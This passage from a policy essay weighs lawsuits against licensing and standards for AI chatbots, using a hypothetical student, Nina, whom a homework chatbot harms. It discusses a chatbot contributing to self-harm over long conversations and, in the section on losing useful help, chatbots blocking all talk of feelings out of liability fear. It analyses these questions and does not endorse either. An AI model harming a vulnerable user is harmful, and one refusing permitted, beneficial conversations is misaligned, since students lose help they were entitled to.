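Their more basic warning is that a feasible rule may not address the harm. They give the example of proposals to restrict language models for fear of biological weapons. They found pointers on Wikipedia substantially similar to the ones from a chatbot that had caused alarm, so controls on laboratories and materials might do more good. In Nina's case, requiring the developer to publish a summary of its training data would be feasible but would not have helped her.

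Disclosure works in the stock market partly because shareholders can sue over false statements, analysts turn long reports into simple signals, and worried investors can sell quickly. Nina's parents have no analyst to compare homework apps for them, and may not know which developer's model the app uses.

Licensing is again difficult because chatbots have no fixed use. Guha and colleagues point out that a tester can imitate common car crashes, but researchers describe the models behind chatbots as "taskless". An agency would also have to decide which updates require a new licence. If it had treated the December update as minor, the version that harmed Nina would have been covered by an approval based on an earlier version.

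The FDA's record with medical devices shows that AI can be licensed for narrow uses. For broader uses, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, warns that a licensing system could take months or years to establish and could impede useful safety research.

Some of this pessimism is out of date. In 2024 Guha and colleagues pointed to a lack of technical consensus on standards, but researchers have since built credible tests of how chatbots respond to people in crisis. These tests are still far too short to cover Nina's six months. The Guha article covers AI in general and deliberately doesn't address whether Congress would pass any of the proposals.

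### The case for putting lawsuits first

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability should be the main legal tool. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that it directly addresses the central problem with advanced AI, which is that companies create risks that other people bear. A company that has to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers that no official has imagined, and to keep looking after release. This is an advantage when a product's uses are open-ended. A legislator might never think that users would confide in a homework app, but its maker could learn this from the chat logs.

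Weil also wants stricter liability than most American courts now apply. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. The comparison suits the training of a dangerous new model better than it suits a homework chatbot, because strict liability covers activities that are both uncommon and dangerous. Even under strict liability, Nina would have to prove causation.

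Weil's main concern is a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes punitive damages that would make companies pay for such risks earlier, in cases where payment is still possible. By 2026 his framework also included insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Both ideas respond to the judgment-proof problem, but the insurance requirement depends on whether insurers are willing to sell the cover.

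Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, favours product liability in particular. Her model is medical products, which both the FDA and the courts oversee. Evidence from a lawsuit can lead the agency to change its rules, and the agency's findings can help courts in later cases. For example, Nina's lawsuit might show that crisis responses got worse after the December update, and a regulator could then require a new test after every update.

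### The case for approval or standards first

Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who give lawsuits an important but smaller role, mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Anderljung and researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere had already proposed requiring developers of the most dangerous models to show that they meet safety standards before getting a licence for wide release. In 2017, Andrew Tutt made a similar proposal for algorithms in general, based on the FDA.

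Their case is easy to understand from Nina's point of view. Money will not undo her injuries, and a verdict in 2031 will come too late for the students who use the app in 2028. Her parents could not have tested the chatbot themselves, any more than patients can test their own medicines. If the homework company has little to lose, the threat of a lawsuit may not have influenced it.

This assumes that the official's test would have found the failure. If the December update broke the crisis response, a routine retest could have found the problem within hours, and this group is right that waiting for an injury makes no sense. But if the failure came from six months of accumulated conversation, the test would have missed it, and the chatbot would have harmed Nina even with approval.

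### The fear of losing useful help

Other critics worry about what companies will stop their chatbots from saying. Suppose 10,000 students confide in the homework app in a year, and it persuades 500 of them to get help but contributes to one suicide attempt. The company may have to pay for the attempt, but it earns nothing extra for persuading the 500. Its cheapest response is to block every message about feelings, whether or not that is good for students.

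The same could happen under a licence or a standard, because the public can see an injury but not the help a student never received. A nervous company might also block questions about sexuality or abuse at home, which some teenagers are afraid to ask an adult. Free-speech groups such as FIRE and the EFF therefore have a point, even about carefully written safety rules. A complete block would also have prevented the good advice Nina received in October.

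The objection is weaker for a homework app than for a general assistant, because students don't depend on it for information about their health. The homework company could also connect Nina to a trained person instead of refusing to answer. A standard can discourage silence by counting it as a failure, as DistressBench does. Lawsuits do less to discourage it, because someone whom a chatbot refused to help will seldom have a claim.

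### The facts in dispute

These groups disagree partly about values, such as how much help it is acceptable to lose in order to prevent one injury. But much of their disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish.

One open question is whether confiding in a chatbot makes serious harm more or less likely. The large trial by MIT and OpenAI could not test this, because every participant used a chatbot. If one person in 10,000 would normally suffer a serious crisis during the study, and a chatbot doubled that risk, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the largest providers could run a trial that large, for example by randomly varying a safeguard among their users.

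Supporters of approval and supporters of lawsuits also disagree about how much a test can predict. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by testing chatbots in short conversations and then checking whether the scores predict failures in real conversations that last for months. They would need chat logs, which providers have but regulators mostly do not. The same logs could help show how many serious failures never lead to a lawsuit, which is the missing figure in Shavell's formula.

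Nobody knows whether companies respond to legal pressure by improving their chatbots or by making them refuse to talk. Researchers could measure helpful replies and refusals in Washington and Oregon before and after those states' new laws take effect, and compare the changes with those in other states. But if a provider changes its chatbot nationwide at once, there will be no unaffected state to compare against.
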